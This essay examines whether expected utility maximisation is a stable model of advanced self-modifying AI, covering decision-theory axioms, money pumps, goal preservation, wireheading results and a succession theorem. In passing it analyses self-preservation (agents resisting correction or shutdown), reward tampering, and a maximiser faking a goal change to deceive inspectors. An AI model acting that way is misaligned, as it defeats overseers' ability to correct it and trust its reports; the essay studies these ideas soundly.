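# Expected utility maximisation as a model of advanced agents: whether it survives self-modification, and what could replace it

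## What the question is and where it came from

Expected utility theory is about how to choose when the results are uncertain. For example, a student considering a biology degree cannot know whether it will lead to a good salary or to unemployment and debt. In the theory, each possible outcome gets a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this rule as normative, meaning that it is about how people should decide, and notes that classical economists often use it to describe how people do decide.

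Writers on AI safety use the theory in a third way, to model how a system far more capable than people would behave. Much of their reasoning assumes that such a system would be an expected utility (EU) maximiser. This assumption needs a defence, because humans are not EU maximisers and it is far from clear that any current training method produces them. One defence is based on self-modification. A sufficiently advanced system could rewrite its own code or build other systems, and so choose what acts in its place. Of the kinds of agent that theorists have described, the EU maximiser seems the least likely to use this ability to become a different kind of agent. The questions are whether this is true and, if not, what could replace EU maximisation in arguments about AI risk.

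### Lotteries, utilities and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Take a diner who likes onion pizza best, pineapple next and mushroom least, and who orders from a careless kitchen. Every order is then a lottery over three pizzas. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent will choose among lotteries as an EU maximiser does if its preferences meet certain conditions, or axioms. The usual modern statement has four:

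- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z, at odds short of certainty either way, is exactly as good to it as Y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them. An agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z may be.

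In symbols, let a lottery L give outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The diner's case illustrates the idea of the proof. We give onion a utility of 1 and mushroom a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between onion and mushroom is exactly as good to the diner as getting a pineapple pizza for sure. If that gamble has a 60% chance of onion, the utility of pineapple is 0.6.

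Suppose the diner now has to choose between two kitchens. The first sends pineapple half the time and mushroom half the time. The second sends onion a quarter of the time and mushroom otherwise. The diner values pineapple as much as a 60% chance of onion and a 40% chance of mushroom, so independence lets us replace the pineapple in the first lottery with that gamble. The first kitchen then offers a 30% chance of onion and a 70% chance of mushroom, which is better than the second kitchen's 25% chance of onion. The formula gives the same ranking, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3 for the first kitchen and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for the second. Without independence, the replacement could change how the diner ranks the kitchens, and without completeness, the diner might be unable to rank them at all.

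The utility scale is arbitrary, so utilities of 100, 60 and 0 would produce the same choices as 15, 11 and 5. More important for AI, the axioms don't limit what the agent wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls this a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. An agent that cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe could satisfy all four axioms.

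Not everyone accepts the axioms as requirements of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be measured on a common scale, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Each has led to alternative theories, some of which are also candidates for describing an advanced agent.

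### Money pumps

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent which breaks them will harm itself by its own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introductory essay for the website Arbital, begins with a diner whose preferences are circular. The diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to switch to pineapple. Before the slice arrives, the seller offers a free switch from pineapple to onion, and then another from onion to mushroom. The diner accepts both and ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less.

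Such a series of offers is a money pump. The diner could have kept both the slice and the penny by refusing every trade, so accepting the trades is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better. No assignment of utilities fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher utility than pineapple, pineapple a higher one than mushroom, and mushroom a higher one than onion. Any consistent ranking of the three pizzas would prevent this loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another.

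Inconsistent exchange rates cause the same trouble. In another of the essay's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, whatever an orange is worth to her in apples.

Arguments of this kind concern an agent's behaviour and don't establish how it works inside. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. He can spend $1,000,000 on one child's liver transplant, $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, an observer can describe him as if he had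 put one consistent price on a life, even if he has never thought of one (setting aside options too large for the money he has left). The essay also argues that, although perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, a powerful machine will look coherent to people if they cannot catch it defeating its own aims. This is a much better reason to expect that EU maximisation will describe the machine's behaviour than to expect a utility function written down somewhere inside it.

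The argument about circular preferences can be extended to all four axioms. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the extended argument in two steps. First, by the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent that does not maximise expected utility violates at least one axiom. Second, an agent that violates an axiom is disposed to make some sequence of choices that will certainly leave it worse off than it could have been. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales examines a version that applies to AI, which holds that sophisticated systems will probably maximise expected utility because they will be competent and exploitable systems are less competent. Bales concludes that this argument fails, and other critics specifically deny that it can establish completeness.

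### Three senses of "consequentialist"

The diner with circular preferences loses the penny by judging each offer on its own. A diner who looked ahead, or who had resolved at the start not to pay for a slice already on its way, would have refused the first trade. Much of the later argument depends on whether an advanced agent must judge offers one at a time. The word "consequentialist" tends to obscure this question because writers use the word in three senses.

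In AI safety, "consequentialist" usually means any agent that chooses actions based on what it expects to result from them, though "goal-directed" is a clearer term. Examples include a person planning a journey and a chess program that searches through possible moves. Expected utility maximisers are one kind of goal-directed agent, but an agent that has gaps in its preferences, or that stops searching when it finds a good enough option, can also be goal-directed.

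In a narrower sense, an agent is consequentialist if its choice depends only on the lotteries over outcomes available to it. If two menus lead to the same lotteries, the agent will choose the same lottery from both, regardless of how it came to face them or what acts they involve. An agent that refuses to lie whatever the results fails this condition, unless having lied counts as part of the outcome.

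How much the condition rules out therefore depends on what may count as an outcome. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* discusses a player whose preferences depend on whether a second player, Barbara, would have started shouting in a situation that never arises. This player is a consequentialist only if consequences may include what Barbara would have done, as well as the actions people actually take. A theorist who is free to expand outcomes in this way can make very odd behaviour fit the condition, but can then predict less about an agent from knowing that it is a consequentialist.

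The third sense, common among decision theorists, is node-by-node choice, in which the agent looks only at what can still happen from each point. This goes beyond the second sense. Suppose a manager has one spare concert ticket and two equally deserving employees, and would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either outright. The first employee wins the toss. A manager who chooses node by node now compares handing over the ticket with tossing again, prefers tossing again, and so never gives the ticket away, whereas a manager who follows the best overall plan made at the start hands it over. Both managers care about lotteries over who gets the ticket, and they differ only in whether they take the earlier toss into account.

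So even if advanced AI will be goal-directed, it does not follow that it will choose node by node. Money-pump arguments for independence commonly assume that agents choose this way.

### Approving a successor

Self-modification adds another standard for judging an agent, one that doesn't involve a trader. A successor is whatever acts after the agent's present choice, whether that is its own rewritten code, a copy, or a new agent it builds. An agent is reflectively consistent if it is willing to approve a successor that decides the way it does. It is reflectively stable if it is willing to approve only successors that decide the way it does, in the respect under discussion.

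An agent can be consistent without being stable. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility clears a threshold, will approve another satisficer, but it may also approve a maximiser if building one clears the threshold. A causal decision theorist, which judges an act only by the effects it causes, fails even consistency, the weaker condition, on the usual analysis, because it will build something that decides by a different rule if given the chance.

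The definition needs the qualification "in the respect under discussion" because an agent's goal can be stable even when most of its design is not. An agent that values only paperclips will ordinarily refuse to build a successor that values something else, because it expects such a successor to make fewer paperclips. But it may willingly replace its planning method, memory or hardware.

People who want safe AI have reasons both to want stability and to worry about it. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski argues that safeguards in a highly capable system are of little use if the system will have a motive to remove them, whether by rewriting itself or by manipulating the people in charge. Demski calls a set of properties "tiling" if it persists through such changes. But an agent that protects its goals from change also protects mistaken goals, and it has a reason to resist anyone who tries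 to correct them. Evidence that EU maximisers are stable would support using them as a model of advanced AI, but it would not be a reason to build one.

### The exchange of December 2022

The question took its present form in an online discussion in December 2022. The opening post asked why arguments for existential risk from AI (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future) still treated the expected utility maximiser as the standard dangerous system. It observed that people pursue goals without maximising expected utility, and that evolution produced them, so at least one powerful search process has produced general intelligence that doesn't maximise expected utility. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned reward during training, need not produce an agent that pursues reward or any other single quantity. On one hypothesis, shard theory,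 it produces an agent with many values, each active only in some contexts. The post also pointed out that the most capable AI systems of the day were not agents. This no longer holds, since leading language models now carry out long tasks as agents.

The post agreed that systems that seek power or outcompete people would be dangerous, with or without a utility function. It objected to supporting that conclusion with a doubtful and unnecessary premise, because anyone who recognised that the premise was weak might dismiss the conclusion too.

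Some participants agreed. Others offered a modest defence of the habit, saying that most of the arguments need only an agent that has goals and is good at achieving them, and that the maximiser is a convenient picture of what such an agent does in the limit. One said the emphasis was historical, because the community had studied decision theory first and then applied its model of an agent to AI, and newcomers kept encountering that model in the introductory texts.

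Two replies went further than convenience and history. The first described EU maximisation as the kind of agent least obviously unstable under reflection of those its writer knew about, and expressly stopped short of claiming that it is stable. The second explained the emphasis by a shortage: good formalisms of goal-directed behaviour weaker than expected utility are lacking, so people who want to reason exactly use the one they have. (A third reply pointed the other way, holding that reflectively stable agents would not update on observations in the usual manner and so might have no utility function.)

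The first two replies are related, because checking whether an agent would preserve its way of deciding requires an exact statement of how it decides. EU maximisation has one, but a mind made of context-dependent values does not yet have one that everyone accepts, so it is hard to prove anything about what such a mind would become. EU maximisation may therefore seem "least obviously unstable" partly because it is exact enough to examine. But exactness also makes instability easier to find, so if people have looked for it and found less than in other theories, that is some evidence in EU maximisation's favour.

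As another participant objected, even the exact theory has a gap here. Classical expected utility theory treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, so the agent's computations use no energy and its actions cannot change its own code. None of the four axioms is about successors. The stability defence needs a broader model, in which building a successor is one of the agent's possible actions and whatever the successor does is part of the outcome.

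### What the stability defence claims

The defence of expected utility (EU) maximisation has two premises. The first is that agents that can redesign themselves will tend to become whatever they would approve of becoming. An unstable kind of agent is therefore a passing phase at best, and a model of advanced agents should describe a kind that lasts. The second premise is that, among the kinds of agent anyone has described well enough to examine, EU maximisers show the least pressure to become something else. The conclusion is that EU maximisation is the best working model available.

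This is a ranking of known candidates. It could fail if someone described a different kind of agent that is just as stable, or found ordinary circumstances in which an EU maximiser would rewrite itself. The premise about time could also be wrong, because some advanced systems may never get the freedom to redesign themselves, or training may keep reshaping them faster than they reshape themselves. Some critics also question the demand for stability, arguing that human values change over a lifetime and many people do not see this as a defect.

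According to *Closest stable alternative preferences*, it is "almost a theorem" that an expected utility maximiser is stable under self-modification and the creation of subordinate agents, provided that several conditions hold. Other agents must care only about the maximiser's decisions, not its internal structure. It must be under no social pressure to become something different. Its limited computing power must not affect its motives. There must also be no problems of self-trust and no acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting one another. An AI system working among people and other AI systems could easily fail to meet the first two conditions, and any physical machine has limited computing power.

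The exploitation argument is separate from the stability defence, though the two often appear together. It concerns whether a trader can guarantee a loss to an agent whose preferences stay fixed. In the stability defence, the agent judges its possible successors by the standards it has now. These tests can give very different results when preferences are circular. A trader can certainly take money from the diner. But suppose the diner must choose among three successors, one that will always eat onion pizza, one pineapple and one mushroom. It prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so knowing that it is exploitable does not settle which successor it would build.

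Conversely, an agent that no trader could exploit might still want to change, for example because others would treat it better if it were built differently. The flaw Bales finds in the exploitation argument therefore does not refute the stability defence, and repairing that argument would not prove the defence. The two are still linked, because an agent that foresees a series of bad trades has a motive to change the disposition that would lead it to make them. This link holds only if the agent expects to be offered such trades and finds a new disposition better than the easier remedy of refusing them.

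The defence depends on a test of which successors an agent would accept, applied to one kind of agent at a time. The agent keeps its present preferences and way of deciding, and chooses from a range of possible successors that includes an unchanged version of itself. The test must specify what the agent can predict about each successor and how others will respond to its choice. An agent that accepts only its own kind is stable in this respect. One that accepts other kinds as well as its own is consistent but not stable, and one that rejects its own kind is neither stable nor consistent.

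## An expected utility maximiser offered a different goal

Suppose someone offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, because he expects that he would murder people after taking it, and by his present values that is bad. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that could rewrite itself to want something else.

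Suppose that if the maximiser keeps its goal, it has an 80% chance of making 1,000 paperclips and a 20% chance of making only 100. Its expected utility is then 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 100 = 820. If it rewrites itself to want staples, its successor will certainly make 5,000 staples and no paperclips. The successor would score that future at 5,000, but the present agent makes the choice, and it counts only paperclips. It therefore compares 820 with 0 and keeps its goal, however easy the new goal would be to achieve.

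A paperclip maximiser values its own desire for paperclips only as a way of getting paperclips, so it would give up that desire in exchange for enough of them. By the same calculation, if a visitor offered the agent 500 paperclips to start wanting staples, it would refuse, since 500 is less than 820, but it would accept 900.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) made this argument standard in thinking about AI risk. The first stage of the argument is that self-improving systems will come to approximate EU maximisers, and the second is that they will then protect their utility functions from change. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro argues for the first stage on the grounds that a system that examines its own design has a reason to remove any inconsistency that a rival could exploit, even if none has found it yet. The weaknesses of this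 exploitation argument affect only the first stage.

Omohundro's reason for the second stage is that self-modification affects everything the agent does afterwards. The benefit of a faster algorithm lasts forever, and so does the damage from a subtle change of goal. If an arsonist talked a book-loving agent into wanting to burn books, the agent would actively work against its old goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the resulting tendency to preserve goals goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, since an agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more.

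### Foresight and the standard of judgement

The argument takes for granted that the agent evaluates a rewrite in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when it doesn't. In their model, the agent does two things at each step: it acts on the world, and it chooses the policy or utility function that will govern its next step. It can always choose to keep the present one. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the value of a future is

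s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …,

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later step counts than an earlier one. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

Their running example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug: a certain command replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the full score of 1. To see who would use the bug, suppose that ten games remain, that a win is worth one point, and that later games count as much as earlier ones. The program would win six games if it kept trying and none if it stopped caring which moves it made. The paper compares three ways of valuing the future, which give these results:

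| Kind of agent | Scores the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a constant score of 1 is optimal for such an agent in every situation, because no score is higher. This is true even of a version that correctly predicts how its successor will play. After the switch, the agent has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving so that it keeps receiving perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop.

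The ignorant agent judges outcomes by the right standard but wrongly predicts its own future behaviour. It assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves whatever it does to itself, so it is indifferent to the bug and may use it by accident. A Mars rover of this kind would see no harm in hitting a rock that damaged its computer, provided it could still drive, because it would expect to drive as skilfully as before. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment, as classical expected utility theory does, typically produce ignorant agents.

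The realistic agent leaves the bug alone. More generally, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. To prove this theorem, suppose an agent that chooses optimally is considering a successor that would act badly after some observation that might occur. Keeping its present policy would do at least as well after every other observation and better after that one. The flawed successor therefore has lower expected utility, and the agent won't choose it. The same reasoning applies when the successor chooses its own successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code with the same behaviour.

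Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed earlier that an agent can behave optimally without ever modifying itself. But this is also true of the ignorant agent, which rates every self-modification as equal to staying the same. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent rates every harmful change as worse than staying the same. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

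"Harmless" here means harmless by the utility function the agent started with, even if that function was a mistake. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, a realistic agent may prefer to freeze the present version. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports wins that never happened. Omohundro discusses a similar robot whose utility is the number in an internal register of games won. Such a robot will increase the number directly, and this leaves its goal unchanged, because the goal was always a high number in the register.

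A more recent objection challenges the standard of judgement itself. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue at that moment and is choosing something that will prevent it.

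Whether an EU maximiser has reason to protect its goals depends on what its utility function counts. If Marian scores futures with a blue wall 1 and all others 0, not pressing the button lowers her expected utility, so she will press it. If she counts an unpainted wall as a failure only while she wants it painted, losing the goal doesn't lower her expected utility. The four axioms allow both utility functions. So the objection is right that some EU maximisers have no reason to protect their goals, and Everitt and colleagues exclude these by assuming that utility never depends on the agent's modifications. The objection doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which counts paperclips whether or not anyone will still want them.

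### When a new goal serves the old one

The theorem also assumes that what the agent observes never depends on how it has modified itself. This rules out anyone who can inspect the agent's goals and treat it differently because of them. If someone can do this, the agent can have good reason to change its goals.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both want the same 1,000 units of metal, and each unit makes one paperclip or one staple. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, but the fight destroys 400 units and leaves 600 for the winner. The paperclip maximiser can then expect 0.5 × 600 = 300 paperclips. If they instead merge into one agent whose utility is the number of paperclips or the number of staples, whichever is smaller, that agent will make 500 of each. The paperclip maximiser prefers 500 paperclips to an expected 300 under its present utility function,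 so it accepts a successor with a different goal, and its rival accepts for the same reason.

The merger works because the rival can check that the paperclip maximiser's goal has really changed. A promise to share would not be enough, because an unchanged maximiser would take all 1,000 units once the rival had disarmed, and the rival can foresee this. Suppose the maximiser fakes the change, and let d be the probability that the rival detects the fraud and fights. Faking then yields an expected 1,000(1 − d) + 300d paperclips, which is more than the 500 from a real change whenever d is below 5/7, or about 71%. The maximiser therefore has reason to really change its goal only if inspection is fairly reliable.

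Threats can work in a similar way. Retaliating against an attacker uses metal and produces no paperclips, so a pure paperclip maximiser may have no reason to do it, and attackers may know this. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, points out that the agent could add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the result to potential attackers. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention a friendlier version, in which an agent comes to value honouring contracts so that others will deal with it. An agent might also get some of these gains by changing how it decides while keeping its goal. Even Gandhi might have a reason to take the pill if, as erratio imagines in an online post, he were the only person able to kill a researcher about to complete a hostile AI.

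Bostrom's list of exceptions includes this kind of signalling and the simpler case in which others just prefer the agent to have certain goals and reward or punish it accordingly. Two other exceptions don't require other agents. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion, or it may delete part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. Omohundro considers these two unlikely to matter much, but the social exceptions are harder to dismiss.

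The damage these cases do to the stability defence depends on what the agent has to become. The merged agent above is still an EU maximiser, so the model still describes how it decides, although a prediction based on its old goal would fail. But the same calculation could also lead an agent to stop being an EU maximiser. If the paperclip maximiser's neighbours would trust only an agent that followed fixed rules, and their trust would lead to enough extra paperclips, it would turn itself into such an agent.

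A series of such changes can also lead far from the original goal, because each new agent judges the next change by its own utility function. The paperclip maximiser could try to prevent this by building in an aversion to any later change that would reduce the number of paperclips. Its partners would then have less reason to trust the merger.

### Wanting to keep a goal and managing to

An agent can have every reason to preserve its goal and still lose it. According to Arbital, wanting stable preferences requires only that an agent choose by consequences and understand how its code affects the world. Having them also requires enough skill at self-modification, or enough caution to leave itself alone when it can't tell what a change would do. (Proving that a successor is safe has difficulties of its own.)

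Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how much a small lack of skill could cost. They took the model of Everitt, Filan and colleagues and replaced the perfect maximiser with an ε-optimiser, an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available expected utility by up to ε. If it can rewrite itself, the expected value it has lost by step t, counting only what it could still have gained from then on, can be as large as

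min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The first term grows exponentially with t, and the second is the most the agent can lose. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound starts at 0.1, a thousandth of the maximum loss of 100. It rises to about 2 by step 301 and about 15 by step 501, and reaches 100 by step 689.

Discounting causes the growth. The paper constructs an agent in which each version acts correctly and hands over to the next until a certain step, after which every version acts as badly as possible forever. With the numbers above, total failure from step 689 onwards reduces utility by just under 0.1 when measured from step 1, so the first version can approve the whole sequence and still count as an ε-optimiser. This example comes within a factor of γ of the bound, so the guarantee can't be much improved under the same assumptions. Setting ε to zero recovers the earlier theorem about realistic agents,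 with the small correction that it holds with probability one rather than in every case.

Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too steep a discount. Self-modification does not add to these agents' losses, because they keep choosing optimally by their own mistaken standards. If an agent's utility function is off by at most ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If its probabilities are off by at most ε, it loses at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, these bounds are 0.2 and about 18 out of 100. The second loss is serious, but the bound is the same at step 500 as at step 1.

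These are worst cases, not predictions of how quickly real agents will decay. The paper assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that these changes have no direct effect on the world, and that no human corrects it. The damage never exceeds ε by the discounted standard the agent starts with, but it matters to people who care about the distant future more than the agent does, for example because they added the discount only to make the computation manageable.

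Even so, the result weakens the inference from perfect maximisers to real ones, because an agent that starts close to a stable kind of agent may not stay close. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason accurately about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

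## A leader choosing a successor: deriving expected utility from stability

The question so far has been whether an expected utility maximiser would stay one. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, instead starts with an agent that need not have utilities, or even preferences. It requires only that the agent choose by results and appoint successors that behave as it does, and proves that any such agent is an expected utility maximiser. If its assumptions held for advanced AI, no alternative could be stable, so the stability defence would no longer depend on comparing expected utility maximisation with the known alternatives.

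The post presents this theorem as an improvement on money pumps. Losing pennies to the seller harms the diner with circular preferences only if the diner cares about pennies, and someone who enjoys travelling in a circle between three cities may be happy to pay for it. Some other derivations of EU maximisation assume from the start that the agent has a utility function and wants more utility, but the succession theorem assumes neither.

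### Scenarios and successors

In the post's example, the head of an organisation is about to retire and doesn't know what decision the successor will face. The post models each possible decision as a scenario, which is an ordered list of lotteries over a fixed, finite set of outcomes, with one lottery for each action. In the scenario (apple, orange), action 1 yields an apple and action 2 yields an orange. Every scenario has the same number of actions, at least two, and an agent may pick one or choose at random.

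The first axiom is consequentialism in the narrower sense, meaning that the agent's behaviour, including the probabilities it uses when it randomises, depends only on this list. It doesn't require the agent to be sensible. An agent that always takes action 1 satisfies the axiom, and so does one that always picks at random.

The second axiom is reflective stability. It concerns a succession setup, which consists of a leader, several candidates and at least two scenarios with known probabilities. Events happen in this order:

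1. The leader appoints a candidate.
2. Chance selects a scenario, with the same odds whoever the leader appointed.
3. The successor acts in that scenario.
4. Chance selects an outcome from the lottery that belongs to the successor's action.

The leader can work out in advance the overall lottery that each candidate would produce. These lotteries form a list, so choosing a successor is itself a scenario. By the first axiom, the leader must respond to it as to any other scenario with the same list.

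A candidate is a valid successor if, in each scenario, it would produce the same lottery over outcomes as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever there is a valid successor, the leader's choice produces the same overall lottery as appointing a valid successor would.

This condition concerns only results, whereas the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, requires the successor to think similarly to the leader. A successor that reached the leader's results by thinking in a completely different way would be valid in the post's sense but might fail Yudkowsky's test. But the post's condition is still very demanding, because the leader must satisfy it in every possible succession setup.

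### An agent that appoints someone unlike itself

One of the post's examples of a consequentialist agent assigns a number to each outcome and picks the action whose expected value is closest to 12. Suppose this agent is a leader who has to appoint a successor, and a fair coin will select one of two scenarios. In scenario 1, the two actions are certain to lead to outcomes worth 10 and 15 respectively. In scenario 2, they are certain to lead to outcomes worth 9 and 20. The leader would take 10 in scenario 1, since 10 is 2 away from 12 and 15 is 3 away. It would take 9 in scenario 2, since 9 is 3 away and 20 is 8 away.

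The leader has two candidates. One behaves exactly like the leader, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5. The other takes 15 in scenario 1 and 9 in scenario 2, so its expected value is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 9 = 12. The leader applies its usual rule and appoints the candidate worth exactly 12, which will take 15 in scenario 1, where the leader would have taken 10.

A maximiser doesn't have this problem. It would take 15 in scenario 1 and 20 in scenario 2, which averages 17.5, and no other pattern of choices has a higher average.

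An agent can want results near 12 and still be stable. Suppose it scores each outcome as minus its distance from 12, so that 10 scores −2, 15 and 9 both score −3, and 20 scores −8. If it maximises the expected score, it will also take 10 and 9, for an average of −2.5. The rival candidate averages −3, so this agent appoints a successor like itself. The unstable agent averages the outcomes first and then measures that average's distance from 12, so an overshoot in one scenario can cancel a shortfall in the other.

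### From stability to a utility function

The theorem shows that every consequentialist agent except an EU maximiser will go wrong like this in some setup. The proof is about the changes that an agent turns down. If a leader produces lottery L when it could have produced L + d, it has turned down the change d. The entries of d are how much the probability of each outcome would rise or fall, so they add up to zero. For example, swapping a guaranteed apple for a guaranteed orange is the change (−1, +1).

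The first step is to show that a stable leader never turns down a change in one scenario and the opposite change in another. Consider the agent that always takes action 1. In the scenario (apple, orange) it takes the apple and turns down the orange, and in the scenario (orange, apple) it does the reverse. Two succession setups expose the problem:

| A fair coin selects | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Valid successor |
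|---|---|---|---|
| Setup 1: (apple, orange) or (orange, apple) | Takes the apple, then the orange: even chance of each | Takes the apple both times: certain apple | Candidate 1 |
| Setup 2: (apple, orange) or (apple, apple) | Takes the orange if it can: even chance of each | Takes the apple both times: certain apple | Candidate 2 |

In both setups the leader faces the same list: an even chance of either fruit, then a certain apple. To be stable, it must choose the even chance in setup 1 and the certain apple in setup 2. But its behaviour depends only on the list, so it makes the same choice in both. The agent that always takes action 1 appoints candidate 1 in both setups, which is a mistake in setup 2.

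The same construction works for any pair of opposite changes. Suppose the leader produces L in one scenario and M in another, and could have produced L + d and M − d. In setup 1, a coin selects one of these two scenarios. The valid successor produces (L + M)/2 on average, and a rival that switches to M − d produces (L + M − d)/2. In setup 2, the second scenario yields M − d whatever anyone does, so the valid successor averages (L + M − d)/2, and a rival that switches to L + d averages (L + M)/2. Both setups give the same list of averages, but the valid successor ranks first in setup 1 and second in setup 2.

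A stable leader therefore never randomises between actions with different results. If it chose a mixture of two lotteries, it could have moved towards either one, so it would be turning down opposite changes in a single scenario. The manager who would rather toss a coin for the concert ticket fails at this first step if outcomes record only who gets the ticket.

Next, suppose the leader turns down change d in one scenario and change e in another. If the first scenario has probability q and the second has probability 1 − q, then appointing a candidate that would accept both changes, instead of a valid one, would change the overall lottery by qd + (1 − q)e. A stable leader turns this down too. The set of changes it turns down is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

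Now compare this set with the set of opposite changes. Both are convex, and by the first step they have no member in common. The hyperplane separation theorem says that some flat surface always lies between two such sets: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on. Both sets contain arbitrarily small changes, so the surface must pass through zero. Take an arrow u at right angles to the surface, pointing away from the changes the leader turns down. It has one component for each outcome, and every change d that the leader turns down satisfies

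u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₙdₙ ≤ 0.

The components of u are the utilities, and the inequality means that no lottery the leader turns down has a higher expected utility than the one it produces.

Only one direction can satisfy the inequality. Suppose two different arrows u and v, both of length 1, satisfied it. Let K be a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, and consider a scenario whose actions lead to K + ku and K + kv, where k is a positive number small enough that both are lotteries. The leader must choose K + ku by the utilities in u and K + kv by those in v, which is impossible. According to the post, the agent's behaviour therefore fixes the direction completely, and the arbitrary scale of utilities comes from writing that direction as a set of numbers.

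### Ties and continuity

The inequality allows ties. For example, the diner at the careless kitchen is indifferent between a certain pineapple pizza and a gamble with a 60% chance of onion and a 40% chance of mushroom. In standard expected utility theory, the diner may take the pineapple one day and the gamble the next. In the succession theorem, switching like this would be another pair of opposite changes, so a stable diner must break the tie the same way every time.

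To break ties, the proof repeats the separation argument inside the flat surface, where all the tied changes lie. This gives a second direction, then a third if necessary, until no ties remain. With n outcomes there are n − 1 directions, ranked by priority, and each serves as a utility function. The agent maximises expected utility according to the first, uses the second only to break ties, and so on. The post defines an expected utility maximiser as an agent that chooses in this way.

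The definition is stricter than the usual one because an agent can fail it through the way it breaks ties. A paperclip maximiser that is indifferent between staples and drawing pins, and takes whichever is listed first, fails for the same reason as the agent with the apples and oranges. But a successor that broke these ties differently would make just as many paperclips, so the "instability" is harmless by the agent's own standards. The post's answer is that indifference has no place in a theory of behaviour, because such a theory deals only with the choices an agent actually makes.

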